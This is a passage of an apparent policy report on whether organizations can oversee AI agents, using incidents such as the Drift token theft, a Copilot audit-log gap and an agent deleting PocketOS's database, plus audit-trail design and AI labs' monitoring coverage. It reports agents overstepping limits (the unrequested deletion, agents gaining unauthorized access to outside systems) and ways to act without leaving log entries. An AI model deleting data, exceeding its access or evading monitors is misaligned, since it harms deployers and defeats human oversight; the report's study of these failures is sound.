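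Microsoft had gaps in its own records too. It tested 46 hypotheses about the theft of the key, and nine months later it still didn't know how or when the group had got it. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file that a system saves when it fails. It soon realized it had no evidence that such a file contained the key, but it didn't correct the statement until March 2024. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, and it had no alert for old keys that were still active.

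The board recommended that cloud providers log all access to such keys and keep the logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years afterward. For a key that dated from 2016 and still worked in 2023, a provider would have to keep the oldest entries for at least nine years.

The board also proposed that providers record every access to customers' business data, including their own access, and keep these security logs for at least six months at no extra charge. Six months is also the EU AI Act's minimum. Microsoft had already begun to change its pricing. In February 2024 it announced free access to more detailed logs for all federal agencies, and the next month the board wrote that Microsoft had sold detailed logging as an extra "until recently". Microsoft also promised "even more robust sensors and logs" in its reply to the board, quoted in Fortune (2024).

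Free logs would have let Commerce look back to 6 June and see what the group had read. They would probably have helped less with detection, because most organizations that already had MailItemsAccessed weren't studying it.

### Theft through a chat agent

Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many of its customers had connected Drift to their Salesforce records through OAuth. In August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy those records. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organizations that might be affected.

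The agent did nothing wrong. The attackers used its access, much as in the Australian Signals Directorate's purchasing-agent scenario, so their activity appeared in customers' logs under Drift's connection.

Salesloft hired Mandiant to investigate and posted the findings on its *Trust Center*. Mandiant found that the intrusion began on 22 March 2025. Between March and June, the attackers used Salesloft's GitHub account, where it kept code, to download files and add a guest user. They then got into Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the customers' tokens. Salesloft canceled the tokens on 20 August, about five months after the intrusion began.

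Cloudflare (2025), an internet security company that used Drift, reconstructed what happened in its own Salesforce account almost to the second:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | An attacker signs in with Drift's credentials and lists the kinds of data in the account |
| 13–14 August | The attacker studies how Cloudflare stores its support cases and checks how much data the system allows a user to request |
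| 16 August | The attacker counts the support cases |
| 17 August, 11:11 | The attacker signs in from a new address and copies the text of the cases in just over three minutes |
| 17 August, 11:15 | The attacker deletes the export job to hide the theft |
| 20 August | Salesloft cancels all Drift tokens for Salesforce and posts a notice |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft tell Cloudflare |
| 2 September | Cloudflare tells its affected customers |

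Recording and retrieval worked for Cloudflare. The deleted job was the main evidence, but the company reconstructed the theft from other logs. In Google's account of the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) also found that the attackers' clean-up had left the logs intact. Some victims had less evidence. Google advised them to check Event Monitoring, the Salesforce product whose full logs cost extra, and to ask Salesforce for the exact queries the attackers ran.

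Cloudflare had the log entries from 12 August, but its review failed to catch the break-in, and it learned of it 11 days later from its suppliers. The main export came four and a half days after the first sign-in. Detection within three days, the median in Sophos's cases, would have been in time to stop the export, but Mandiant's median of 14 days would have been too late. Cloudflare sells security, so lack of expertise can't explain the failure. The company writes that it can be difficult to capture logs of what one outside service does in another, but that security teams must have them.

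During the response, Salesloft gave customers a list of the only internet addresses that genuine Drift traffic comes from. A simple rule that compared each sign-in with this list would have raised an alert on 12 August. A person reading the log might have seen nothing unusual, because the attacker's address belonged to Amazon's cloud, where Drift also ran.

To use such a rule, a company has to know what each outside service connects to. On 26 August, Google reported Salesloft's view that only customers who had linked Drift to Salesforce were affected. Two days later, Larsen and colleagues warned that all of Drift's connections might be compromised, because an attacker had also used Drift tokens to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts. Any customer without a list of those connections had to make one during the emergency.

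Once Cloudflare knew about the theft, it disconnected every outside service from its Salesforce account, searched the stolen text for passwords and keys, and replaced 104 of its own access tokens that customers had pasted into support messages. It also began changing the credentials of connected services every week. The wholesaler could disconnect a chat agent just as quickly, but would probably have to hire someone to search years of customer messages for passwords.

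### Files that Copilot opened without a trace

In the Salesforce thefts, the logs were accurate, but nobody read them in time. A fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot, by contrast, would have led even a careful reader of the log to the wrong conclusion.

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training and monitoring company, was testing a product that used Microsoft's audit log when he noticed that Copilot sometimes gave him information from a file without leaving the usual log entry. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that users could also cause this deliberately, so an employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential files without leaving a record. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes the gap slightly more narrowly, as an audit event that didn't capture the file's name. In either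 case, an investigator who searched the log for the file would not have found Copilot's access to it.

Korman reported the problem to Microsoft at once. Microsoft rated it "important" and scheduled the full fix for 17 August, 44 days after he found it. Microsoft gave the flaw no public identification number because customers didn't have to install anything, and it told Pistachio that it had no plans to notify customers. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same flaw a year earlier. heise online's *AI assistant* also reports that Microsoft had known of it for months.

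Neither Pistachio nor Microsoft has described any harm from the gap, but harm would be hard to discover because the evidence would have been in the missing entries. Investigators normally treat the lack of an entry as a sign that nobody opened a file. A hospital might search its log to check whether an employee had viewed a patient's records, find nothing and close the case. The fix did not restore the entries that Copilot had already failed to write.

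A conventional audit would probably have missed the problem, because logging was on and any sample of the existing entries would have been accurate. Korman found the gap because he knew what Copilot had just done and looked for the matching entry. A deployer can run the same kind of test in a few minutes by having an agent open five files and change three records, then checking that all eight actions appear in the log.

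The test needs repeating because a provider can change an online service at any time. Pistachio found that Copilot's behavior had changed by 10 July, while Microsoft's status page still listed the report as under examination. A basic test can also miss a fault like this one, which appeared only in certain circumstances. But similar tests have found other gaps. Datadog Security Labs found that some changes to the settings of agents built in Copilot Studio produced no log entries, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged.

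### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 it was using Cursor, an AI coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent sent one command to Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The command deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds.

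Crane published his account the next day. He could say what the command had targeted, what it had deleted and how long it had taken, which was enough to establish what the agent had done. He asked the agent why it had done it, and it replied with a list of the safety rules it had broken. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything, that it had been trying to fix a credential mismatch, and that it had "guessed instead of verifying."

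The agent's explanation of the deletion is too weak to show that it chose to ignore its safeguards, although Computing takes it as evidence of that. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not explain its actions, and the warning applies even more to an explanation written afterward. Crane could check the agent's claim that nobody had requested the deletion against his team's instructions to it. For the rest of what happened, the record of the steps before the deletion, including the error the agent ran into and the files it read, would be better evidence than the agent's account.

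Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor. Railway's system deleted the volume (storage unit) without asking for confirmation, and the volume held both the database and its backups. Railway at first indicated that it couldn't recover the data. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that it had recovered the data, apparently in full, by 27 April. Railway already delayed some deletions by 48 hours, and it extended this delay to more of them after the incident.

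Better logs would not have saved the database, because even someone who read every action within the hour would have seen the deletion too late. A request for approval might have helped, although most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. The 48-hour delay is more reliable because the deletion can still be stopped after a reviewer has missed it. Someone still has to notice within those two days, which is easy when the whole database disappears but much harder when an agent deletes a few hundred old invoices.

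An audit could have prevented the loss. An auditor could have found both weaknesses without reading any logs, by asking where PocketOS kept its backups and what the agent's credentials allowed it to delete.

### Who noticed, and how

| Incident | Who noticed | Time to detection | Capacities that worked | Capacities that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-0558 at the State Department | Its own analysts, from a log | 2 days | Recording, retrieval, review, acting on findings | None in its own team |
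| Storm-0558 at the Commerce Department | Microsoft | 17 days | Acting on the warning | Recording, retrieval, review |
| Drift at Cloudflare | Salesforce and Salesloft | 11 days | Recording, retrieval, acting on the warning | Review |
| Copilot's missing entries | Outside researchers | Unknown, but the flaw stayed open for about a year after the first report | None | Recording, audit |
| PocketOS | The company itself | Within a day | Recording, at least of the deletion | Review before the action, audit |

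Only the State Department found its problem by checking its logs. It applied a narrow rule to one valuable log, comparing the programs that opened its mail with those that normally did. A similar check, comparing sign-ins with a list of known addresses, might have caught the Drift attackers. Both checks need few resources once someone has listed the expected programs or addresses, and neither requires a person to read thousands of log entries.

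Deployers could write rules like these for their agents, with alerts for when an agent signs in from a new address, opens a kind of record it has never used, or exports far more data than usual. Such rules would help against stolen credentials and some runaway agents, but not in the wholesaler's case, where the agent used its normal account to make a normal kind of change to the wrong customer's record.

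### Incidents that nobody writes up

Most incidents have no detailed account. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells data security software, collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. This count can't be turned into a rate because it is unclear how many agents were running or how many other cases stayed private. A collection like this is also more likely to include a deleted database than a wrong address, because a deleted database stops the business and makes a good story.

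Companies may also report one incident and not another. In August 2026, OpenAI published an official report on the failures that led to its agents' breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Washenko, 2026, *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*). The following week, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki forum. OpenAI had not disclosed that incident, according to *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026). Customers likewise learned of the gap in Copilot's log from Pistachio, not Microsoft.

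Published cases probably make logs look better than they are, because a company needs records to write a detailed account, and when the records are missing there is usually no account. Storm-0558 is an exception, since the theft of the key remained unexplained but the victims were important enough for a government inquiry. Salesloft's case is less clear, because the company may not know how the attackers got into its GitHub account, or may have decided not to publish the answer. CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained this. The later summary of Mandiant's findings mentions the access tokens the attackers used there, but not how they obtained them.

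Successes and minor failures also go unreported. If an employee reads the log, spots a wrong address and quickly corrects it, nobody publishes an account of it. If a wholesaler can't work out why a pallet went to the wrong building, it will probably apologize, send another pallet and do nothing more.

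## Tests of better logs and automated review

The wholesaler could probably explain the misdirected pallet if a single record linked the customer's email, the agent's search and the change of address. Software can produce such records, and early tests suggest it can do so quickly. It is less certain that software can review them well enough to make up for missing human reviewers, even at the companies that build the agents.

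### What an audit trail has to contain

The person who investigates an agent's mistake usually wasn't there when it happened, and can't rely on the agent to explain itself afterward. She needs six things from the audit trail:

| Item | Entry in the wholesaler's case | What she can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The customer's email, with its number and time of arrival | Why the agent changed anything |
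| Identity and permissions | The agent's own account, the clerk it works for, and its right to edit addresses | Whether the agent, the clerk or a script made the change |
| Tool call | The command to update a record, with the customer number and new address | Exactly what the agent tried to do |
| Data touched | The two similar names that the search returned, and the old address | How the agent came to pick the wrong customer |
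| Result | The database's confirmation that it saved the change | Whether the change took effect |
| Approval | The name of the person who approved it, or a note that nobody had to | Whether anyone checked |

Programmers often add logging to some of an agent's tools and forget others. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, proposes attaching the same recording code to every tool. The code writes an entry before the tool runs and another when it finishes or fails, so the log contains the attempt even if the program crashes halfway.

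A log entry can leave out so much that it is useless to an auditor. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a log that records a database query but not what the agent asked for or what it got back. They therefore measure separately how many actions appear in the log and how much of each action an auditor could reconstruct.

A rule can also be impossible to check because the log leaves out a type of information. Suppose the wholesaler requires a clerk to approve every address change for its largest customers. If the log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell whether the agent obeyed the rule, no matter how many entries the log has. Nian and colleagues prove this for any rule that a computer could check from the log, and they treat "undecidable" as a third result alongside "complied" and "violated".

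The order of events matters too. In another example, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites the message and gets a person's approval. An auditor who sees only the final email would think nothing unusual had happened.

Permissions are harder to record than identity because several parties may have passed them on. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces authority from a person to the organization, then to the main agent, any agents under it, and finally the tool. The wholesaler's clerk might be allowed to change addresses but not credit limits. If she asks an agent with wider permissions to raise a credit limit, the database will accept the change, and only a record of the whole chain will show that she had no right to request it.

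Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on such systems. They concluded that few documented deployments can reliably trace every important action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let someone challenge it afterward.

### Making changes to a log visible

Investigators also need to know that nobody has altered the log. A common method uses hashes, short fingerprints that software calculates from data. Changing one digit of an address produces a completely different hash. In a tamper-evident log, the hash of each entry also depends on the hash of the entry before it:

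hash of entry 3 = H(contents of entry 3, hash of entry 2)

H is the function that calculates the fingerprint, or hash. If someone edits entry 2, its hash changes and no longer matches the one used for entry 3. An auditor can find the edit by recalculating the hashes in order.

A person with full control of the log could recalculate every hash after making a change. A company can guard against this by signing the entries with a key that the log's administrators don't hold, or by regularly storing the latest hash with someone else. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain for this purpose.

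Nian and colleagues rank logs from least to most protected: logs with no protection, logs that only accept new entries, logs with linked hashes, and signed logs that outsiders can verify. Only two of the agent oversight approaches they surveyed had any protection that would reveal tampering.

These methods protect whatever is in the log, even if it is wrong. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) points out that a valid signature doesn't show that a record is complete or true. The Copilot log with missing entries could have passed every hash check, because Copilot never wrote those entries. If the wholesaler's agent used the clerk's account, a signed log would preserve the clerk's name instead of the agent's.

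An agent's transcript is weaker evidence than a log entry made by the system that ran the tool, because the transcript can contain spoofed tool calls. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of the Hugging Face incident that found spoofed calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

Tamper-evident logs are most useful when an attacker might benefit from changing the log, or when the company that keeps it might, as in a dispute with a customer. They would add little in the wholesaler's case, because the employee's problem is that the entries are in three places.

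### Tests of recording software

*Auditable Agents* also contains some of the few measurements of the overhead of making such records. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. When the agent tries to use a tool, Aegis scans the details of the call for signs of risk, applies the company's rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person. It also writes a signed log entry with the tool's name, the full details of the call, the output, the time and the decision.

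In 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so users wouldn't notice. An agent that takes 500 actions a day would lose about four seconds in total. Aegis works with 14 toolkits for building agents, which suggests that companies could add this kind of recording without rebuilding their agents.

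Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in the test, but it wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. At that rate, the 200-agent example would produce about 1,200 false alarms a day, enough to occupy 25 reviewers at ten minutes each. With so few false alarms in the test, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.6%. The researchers also chose the attacks themselves, and blocking them doesn't show that Aegis would catch ordinary mistakes, such as entering an address for the wrong customer.

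The records showed which agent made each call and in which session, but not always the full chain of people and agents that led to the call. The wholesaler's employee would know which agent changed the address but might not know who had asked it to.

To find out how common security flaws are in agent software, Nian and colleagues used a report from another of their tools, a security scanner. The scanner found 617 flaws in six open-source agent projects and classed 269 as critical. In 64% of the findings, one of the agent's tools accepted input from the model without checking it. The researchers argue that a system with such flaws can't be trusted to produce reliable records.

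This is indirect evidence at best, because a tool can accept unchecked input and still log it perfectly. Only 134 of the findings were in the highest confidence category. The projects include MLAgentBench, a test of how well agents do machine learning research, and Generative Agents, which simulates human behavior, so the results may not apply to the products a wholesaler would buy.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they built all the tools they tested and have not yet fully audited a working system. The short delay is the most convincing result because it depends least on which attacks or projects they chose. The delay measurement does not include the work of storing and searching months of records.

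### Formats and records from several organizations

Companies could join their records more easily if all agent software used the same format. According to Kainan and Hershman, no standard for recording how agents produced a result is in wide use yet. They work for JFrog, which sells tools for managing software development, and they compare formats from that field:

| Format | What it describes | What it leaves out |
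|---|---|---|
| SPDX and CycloneDX | The components of a piece of software | Which agent session introduced a component |
| in-toto and SLSA | The steps that produced a piece of software | Which agent sessions affected a given change |
| TRACE (a draft) | One agent run, including the model, the policy in force and a hash of the tool calls | The code change or release that resulted |

Kainan and Hershman propose a format that starts from an outcome, such as a change to a program or a resolved support case, and lists every agent session that contributed to it. The wholesaler could use the customer's request number to find all the steps that followed from the request. The format requires the name of an accountable person, but naming the model and the human reviewers is optional. A record could therefore comply with the format without showing whether anyone had checked the agent's work. The paper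 reports no results from using the format.

Even with a shared format, different organizations hold different parts of the record. The wholesaler has the database log, the agent's provider has a record of the steps in between, and a supplier may have the order that the agent placed. Each might refuse to share its log because the log also contains information about other customers. Nian and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how organizations that each hold part of the record could reach a joint verdict without any of them seeing all of it.

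Links also disappear when people or programs copy an agent's work into an email or report. Nian and colleagues tested a way to recover some of them by hiding a statistical signal in each agent's text as it writes. With four to six agents working together, the method correctly attributed 82% to 87% of the text, measured in tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). In a harder test, with all the agents' names removed, its attributions to an agent were correct only 22% to 24% of the time. Other methods reached at most 4%.

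Companies would have to add the signal before anything went wrong. Because it identifies only who wrote a text, it could help show which of several agents drafted a misleading message to a customer, but not which one changed an address.

### What complete logs expose

The more a log contains, the more harm it can do if someone steals or misuses it. A full log of the wholesaler's agent would include a second copy of each customer email the agent read, including names, phone numbers and complaints. It might also contain passwords, since people are likely to paste secrets into requests to agents, as Cloudflare's customers did in support messages.

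A log of everything employees ask an agent to do is also a detailed record of how they work, and a manager could use it to judge their performance. The company therefore has to limit who can read the log and keep a second log of who does.

Data protection law conflicts with advice to record everything. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to collect no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues suggest recording selectively, removing personal details, encrypting entries or storing hashes instead of text, but they haven't shown which of these methods would keep enough detail for an audit.

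Deletion is a particular problem for logs with linked hashes. If a customer asks the wholesaler to delete her data and it removes an entry from the middle of the log, the remaining hashes no longer match. The wholesaler can avoid this by storing the emails separately and putting only their hashes in the log. It can then delete an email without breaking the log. The hash still proves that the agent read something at that time, but a later investigator can't find out what it was.

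The wholesaler could also log just the email's number, because the message is already in the mailbox. This is cheaper and exposes less information, but it works only while the message stays in the mailbox. In the earlier example of the wrong discounts, the accountant started looking after seven months, so the company would have needed to keep its email at least that long.

### How much review time AI could save

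Security operations centers were among the first to use AI for review, but in the SANS Institute's 2026 survey, more of them used it outside a defined workflow (43%) than within one (36%). The most common approach was to use a vendor's product without customizing it (38%), while 20% built their own tools.

These figures measure how widely security teams use AI, so they are a poor guide to how much reviewing the AI does. An analyst who asks a chatbot to explain an error message counts as a user, just like one whose software closes hundreds of alerts overnight. Crowley, who wrote the survey report, warns of "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge." He recommends that teams start with AI tools for problems they have already documented and measure the results.

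A useful measurement would include the real threats that the AI dismisses and the time people spend checking its answers, as well as how quickly it works. The 200-agent example shows why. Assume that AI can either prepare each of the detector's alerts so that a person can decide in three minutes, or close 95% of the false alerts alone while wrongly closing 5% of the real ones:

| Method | Alerts a person sees each day | Reviewers needed | Harmful actions that reach a person |
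|---|---|---|---|
| No AI after the detector | 1,009 | 21 | 9.5 |
| AI prepares each case and a person decides | 1,009 | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| AI closes most false alerts alone | 59 | 1.2 | 9.0 |

The company saves the most work by letting the AI close alerts without a person, but then nobody sees the AI's mistakes. The AI would close about 950 alerts a day and make one mistake every two days. Reviewers who checked closed alerts at random would have to spend 333 hours reading about 2,000 of them to find one error. Planted errors would again be a faster test.

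If the AI only prepares cases, reviewers may simply accept its conclusions. All 9.5 harmful actions would reach a reviewer, but one with three minutes and a persuasive explanation that an alert is harmless may not look further.

In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, the automated check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did. But those commands were clearly dangerous, and the gap could be much smaller, or even reversed, for mistakes that only someone who knows the customers would recognize.

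### How AI developers monitor their own agents

OpenAI and Anthropic use large numbers of agents internally and have more expertise and computing power than almost any other deployer. If they can't monitor all their agents, a wholesaler is unlikely to do so with the same methods.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes monitoring after an action from measures that can block it, such as code review and sandboxes that isolate an agent from other systems. According to ai.rud.is (2026), a blog that examined the report, roughly half of the tokens that Anthropic's agents process reach an automated monitor at some point. A second automated stage filters out false positives and passes about 50 agent runs a week to researchers.

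Reviewing 50 runs at half an hour each would take 25 hours, less than one full-time job. Many medium-sized companies could afford that much human review if they had software that could choose the right 50. But without knowing how many runs were harmful, a company couldn't tell whether the 50 included most of the harmful ones.

Two outside researchers examined OpenAI's system more closely in a three-week exercise that began on 21 July, described in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026). One was from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the other was from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had access to OpenAI's code and the monitor's settings, interviewed about a dozen employees, and wrote a 61-page report for the company.

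Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports the two organizations' estimate that monitoring covers roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic. Even with their expertise and access to the code, METR and Redwood Research couldn't narrow the estimate to less than a 19-point range, and few deployers could do better for their own agents.

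The coverage figures for the two companies aren't directly comparable, because tokens measure the amount of text, and a few long documents can account for many of them. OpenAI was also expanding its system during the exercise, which covered only the version in place up to 21 July. The researchers found several weaknesses. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected the safeguards it uses in practice, but METR hasn't checked this.

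However good a monitor is, it can't catch harmful actions it doesn't cover. If harmful actions are spread evenly, the share it catches is its coverage multiplied by its detection rate. The example's detector catches 95% of the harmful actions it examines. With half of all actions covered, it would catch 47.5% of the harmful ones, or about five of the ten each day. With coverage of 75% to 94%, it would catch seven to nine. It would catch fewer if the uncovered agents were the riskiest.

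According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring doesn't cover all use of its agents, but describes the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version of its report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one section of the internal report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

The reviewers call their review relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's report and didn't test the system. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. According to ai.rud.is, a METR employee had earlier spent three weeks testing the monitoring directly and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Anthropic may have good security reasons for withholding details of these weaknesses, but people who read only the public report can't tell how serious the remaining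 ones are.

Another Anthropic review shows that stored records are valuable even when nobody reads them at first. After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic searched old transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 30 July, reports three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. Anthropic already had the records, but found these cases only after another company's incident prompted it to look. The cases occurred in tests, so they don't show how well Anthropic monitors agents in everyday work.

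Anthropic now wants AI developers to publish regular figures on oversight. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how well the company can oversee and intervene in its agents' actions. The company also plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to its own risk staff's, which would let them check a coverage figure against the actual systems, as Rein and Kaufman did at OpenAI.

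### Whether AI can check AI

An automated reviewer can make mistakes too, so someone has to check it. The problem is worse if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. The wholesaler's agent confused two customers with similar names, and a reviewer built on the same model might confuse them again.

Adding a second automated reviewer helps only if it catches harmful actions that the first one misses. Suppose each reviewer misses 5% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 0.25% of harmful actions, which in the 200-agent example is one every 40 days. If they miss the same actions, the company still misses one every two days. Using a model from a different provider may reduce the overlap, but a deployer can find out how much only by testing both reviewers on the same known errors.

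Supporters of automated review can reply that it only has to choose what people read better than chance does, even if it isn't reliable enough to replace them. In the example, one reviewer who reads a random 1% of actions will see a harmful one about every ten days. If a detector flags actions and an AI closes most of the false alerts, the remaining alerts would take slightly more than one reviewer to read and would include nine harmful actions a day. Even if the detector and the AI together caught only a fifth of the harmful actions, the reviewer would see two a day.

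This is a strong argument for using AI to direct reviewers' attention, as long as the company keeps the full log and doesn't treat the absence of an alert as proof that nothing went wrong. It is weaker for errors the AI consistently overlooks, because reviewers would see fewer of them than in a random sample. A company can limit that risk by having reviewers spend part of their time on a random sample.

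Simple rules can cover some of the same gaps. Before the wholesaler's agent changes a customer's address, ordinary software could check whether the request came from an email address already in that customer's record. The check doesn't depend on a model's judgment, and it would have stopped this change because the email came from a different customer. It would also stop some correct changes, such as one requested by a customer's new purchasing manager, and an employee would have to call the customer to confirm them.

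## What should follow if capacity falls short

The address check takes the wholesaler little work because it prevents a mistake that staff would otherwise have to look for afterward. Policymakers could encourage controls like this one. They could also pay for more reviewers, require providers to supply better logs, limit how many agents a company runs, or help companies share staff.

| Response | Capacities it supplies | Who pays |
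|---|---|---|
| Keep duties on deployers, and fund staff and training | All five, if there is enough money | Deployers, or taxpayers where there is a subsidy |
| Make providers log by default | Recording, keeping and retrieving | Providers at first, then probably their customers through prices |
| Restrict what agents may do | None, but less work needs review | Deployers, whose agents become slower or less useful |
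| Tie agents to proven review capacity | None, but the work can't outgrow the reviewers | Deployers, who adopt agents later |
| Share reviewers among firms | Mainly review, and some auditing | Client firms, or taxpayers for public services |

### Paying deployers to do the work

The EU AI Act and the Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance already rely on deployers for oversight but leave them to find the staff. The argument for this approach is that few companies hire reviewers until they have to, so requiring review leads them to build the capacity for it.

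British companies' experience with security certificates offers some support. Cyber Essentials is a government-backed certificate for five basic kinds of control, such as firewalls and software updates. DSIT and the Home Office found that the share of large businesses that require suppliers to have some security certification rose from 21% to 41% in a year. Over the same period, the share with Cyber Essentials rose from 5% to 12% among small businesses and from 21% to 35% among large ones. One small technology firm was looking into the certificate "purely because clients are asking for it."

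Both increases may have had another cause, such as that year's widely reported cyberattacks. Reviewing agents also takes people every day, unlike a firewall, which a company can set up once. The US logging mandate is a closer parallel, and only three of 23 agencies met its final deadline.

The funding would also have to grow with the number of agents. The company with 200 agents already needs 29 to 35 employees to keep up with its detector's alerts. Training might help the owner of a five-person firm recognize an agent's errors, but it wouldn't give her time to look for them. Hiring more reviewers wouldn't remove the low-prevalence effect either.

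Supporters can reply that the deployer chooses the agent, its tasks and its permissions, and that a firm with no duty would have little reason to choose carefully. That is a good reason to keep deployers responsible, but not to prescribe their review methods. Anthropic argues that requiring a person to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits," and that the focus should be on whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from looser rules, but the low refusal rate in its experiment supports the argument.

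### Logs from the provider by default

CISA has asked software makers to take over part of the work. One of the seven voluntary goals in its *Secure by Design Pledge* for makers of business software is to help customers gather evidence of intrusions. The pledge suggests including logs of sign-ins, changed settings and access to business data in the basic version of a product, and suggests that cloud services keep these logs for a set period, such as six months, at no extra charge.

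CISA and FBI's *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025) is stricter. It calls the lack of such logs dangerous in products used for critical infrastructure, and recommends storing logs for at least six months and using a standard format that other software can read.

If every provider turned on logging by default in every subscription, the wholesaler would have entries from its email service, database and agent platform. Each provider would build the logging once, which would spare thousands of customers from configuring it themselves. Default logging would also have given most victims of the 2023 Microsoft email theft a log they lacked because it was sold at extra cost.

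But both documents are voluntary. A company that signs the pledge promises a good-faith effort for one year and chooses how to show progress. For logging, it can do this by publishing a roadmap. CISA doesn't verify the results. About 300 companies had signed by the time the two officials who helped lead the campaign resigned, according to Nextgov's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025). Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA's acting director remained committed to the principles but said the agency's approach would "evolve."

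A legal requirement would probably reach more firms than pledges or buyers' questions. Customers could demand logs, and CISA has published questions for them to ask when they buy software. But DSIT and the Home Office found that only 22% of businesses consider cybersecurity to a large extent when buying software. One medium-sized firm in wholesale or retail pointed out that its new customer database didn't support multi-factor authentication, a basic protection against stolen passwords, but adopted the database anyway.

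A more serious objection is that default logging would leave a few providers with records of what millions of agents read and did. A thief could steal many companies' data from one place. CISA's logging guide warns that central storage can become a "fragile chokepoint," as Zorz reports. If a provider's own agent caused the harm, the provider would also control the main evidence. Customers can't count on providers to report faults in their logs, since Microsoft had no plans to tell customers about the gap in Copilot's log.

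Providers can reduce both risks by sending each customer its logs every day and deleting their own copies after a short time. If a provider then changed an old entry, the customer's copy would show the difference. Customers could also test the logs by checking whether they correctly record a few known actions.

Some providers can't supply a full audit trail even if they want to. Anthropic, for example, can't reliably tell which requests from a customer's software belong to the same agent session. The company that builds or hosts the agent usually knows more, so a logging rule would have to apply to that company too. The rule would also have to require the shared identifier that the accountant lacked when she traced the wrong discounts.

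### Giving agents less that needs review

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Until security practices and standards mature, they say, organizations should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains." They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task is worth doing at all before giving it to an agent.

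In *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS*, the research firm Forrester says the agencies' advice is aimed at governments and critical infrastructure, but expects other organizations to adopt it too. The article also promotes Forrester's own framework, which requires a person to approve actions with irreversible effects.

To apply the advice, a company sorts the agent's possible actions by how much harm they could do, how likely that harm is, and whether someone could undo them. The agencies want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. The company then gives the agent only the permissions its task requires, and any powerful permissions expire quickly.

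The wholesaler's agent could keep permission to edit addresses but have no access to credit limits. The database would store each old address so that a clerk could restore it, and the warehouse would hold the first delivery to any new address until someone had called the customer. Address edits would then need no approval, because someone would check each new address before any goods were sent there.

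In the 200-agent example, suppose that 0.5% of the 100,000 daily actions are irreversible and that a person spends five minutes on each. These 500 approvals would take about 42 hours a day, or five people, compared with 21 for the detector's alerts and 104 for a quick look at every action. But the result depends heavily on the share of actions that are irreversible:

| Irreversible actions | Approvals a day | Hours a day | Reviewers needed |
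|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 500 | 42 | 5.2 |
| 0.8%, Anthropic's estimate | 800 | 67 | 8.3 |
| 9.3%, if every task ends with an email | 9,300 | 775 | 97 |

Anthropic's estimate counts an email to a customer as irreversible, but nearly half of its data came from software engineering, where agents mostly change code. An agent that answers customers might send an email at the end of every task, so reviewing only its irreversible actions would take almost as many reviewers as reviewing everything. The company could avoid this by letting the agent send routine confirmations from a fixed template and requiring approval only for messages that promise money or change a price.

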